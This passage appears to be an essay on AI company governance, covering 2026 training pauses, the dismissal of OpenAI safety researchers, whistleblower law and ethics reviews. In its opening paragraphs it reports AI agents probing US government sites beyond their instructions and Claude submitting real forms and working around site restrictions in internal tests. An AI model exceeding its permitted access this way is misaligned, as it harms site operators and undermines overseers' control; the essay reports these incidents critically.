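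OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. But OpenAI later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If that is right, staff stopped training before the disclosure, so publicity from it can't have been the reason. OpenAI was already under plenty of outside pressure, though. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rival companies earlier that month.

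Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations in October, after Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. The change hurts safety as well as research, because testers will learn less about how the model behaves on the real web.

These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work, but each came after models had done something alarming, and each was about keeping models under control. They don't show that anyone could stop a well-behaved model because its intended use was wrong.

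Staff with the power to stop work can also become less likely to use it over time. If they get 20 urgent alerts a week and one in 500 is real, they would see a real one about every 25 weeks. By then, clearing alerts within half an hour might have become a habit. Managers could test for this by occasionally staging an emergency and seeing whether anyone stops the work.

The conditions for restarting matter too. In September, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider can't check a company's confidence, so the company could publish what has to be fixed before a restart and have someone outside the project confirm that the fixes were made.

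### Staff who object

Somebody has to notice a reason to stop and be willing to say so. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative signals block a launch should make that easier for its testers, but employees will also watch what happens to colleagues who raise concerns.

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

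ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes both sides' accounts. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

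OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that handles dangerous capabilities has to control what its employees share, even with evaluators it has invited. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything they think could get them dismissed too, such as giving an outside evaluator a frank answer. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone independent hear appeals against dismissal.

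The law offers only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, and it offers little help to an employee who thinks a product is wrong but not catastrophic.

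In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies doubted their strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe.

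"Many" could mean dozens of people or hundreds, and staff who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the report shows that the dismissals hadn't silenced everyone. It would be useful to know whether the companies' review records include the same doubts and name the people who answered them. A review misses some of its best evidence if employees will share their doubts only with journalists.

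Some experimental evidence supports encouraging sincere dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups produced more original ideas when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A company that assigns an employee to argue against each launch may therefore benefit less than it hopes, especially if everyone knows the objections are insincere.

Aviation has a better model. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The system has received well over a million reports, though nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented.

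The US State Department's Dissent Channel shows that a protected channel for dissent can still have little effect. Since 1971, diplomats have been able to use it to challenge policy, with a right to a reply and a ban on reprisals. In 2016, 51 of them used it to urge air strikes against the Syrian government, and the policy didn't change. The officials who rejected the advice may have been right. But if a channel goes for years without affecting any decision, staff will probably conclude that their leaders don't take it seriously, as employees do when managers ignore the values in a values-oriented program.

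### A written answer to the moral question

No leading AI developer seems to publish a rule requiring a written judgment on whether a release is right, separate from the finding that the model is safe enough. OpenAI comes closest by requiring itself to document why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. The safety cases it is working towards are arguments about risk, so they needn't cover who benefits or what else the company could do.

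Before a company sells a companion chatbot to teenagers, the executive in charge might have to write a page on who gains, who is likely to be hurt, whether those people had any choice, what the alternatives are, and why the company should go ahead anyway. The executive would attach the safety report but could not submit it in place of that page.

Psychologists have found that having to justify a decision improves thinking only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it, and people who know what the audience wants tend to move towards that. An executive who writes the justification a week before launch, for a chief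 executive who has announced the date, is already committed and knows what the audience wants.

Some AI conferences have also introduced formal ethics reviews. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss their work's broader impact, then moved to a checklist the next year. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that NeurIPS's 2021 ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection, and that ICLR screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. But the paper found that earlier studies had not considered whether such reviews change the research itself.

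The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that research funders often ask about a project's benefits to the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. A company that asked its executives to describe "the positive impact of this release" would likewise give them little reason to mention harms.

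Formal review can improve moral judgment when it includes a separate moral answer, as it did at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2019, Axon's outside ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The board had no power to stop the drones, but its members could tell the public that the board had opposed them.
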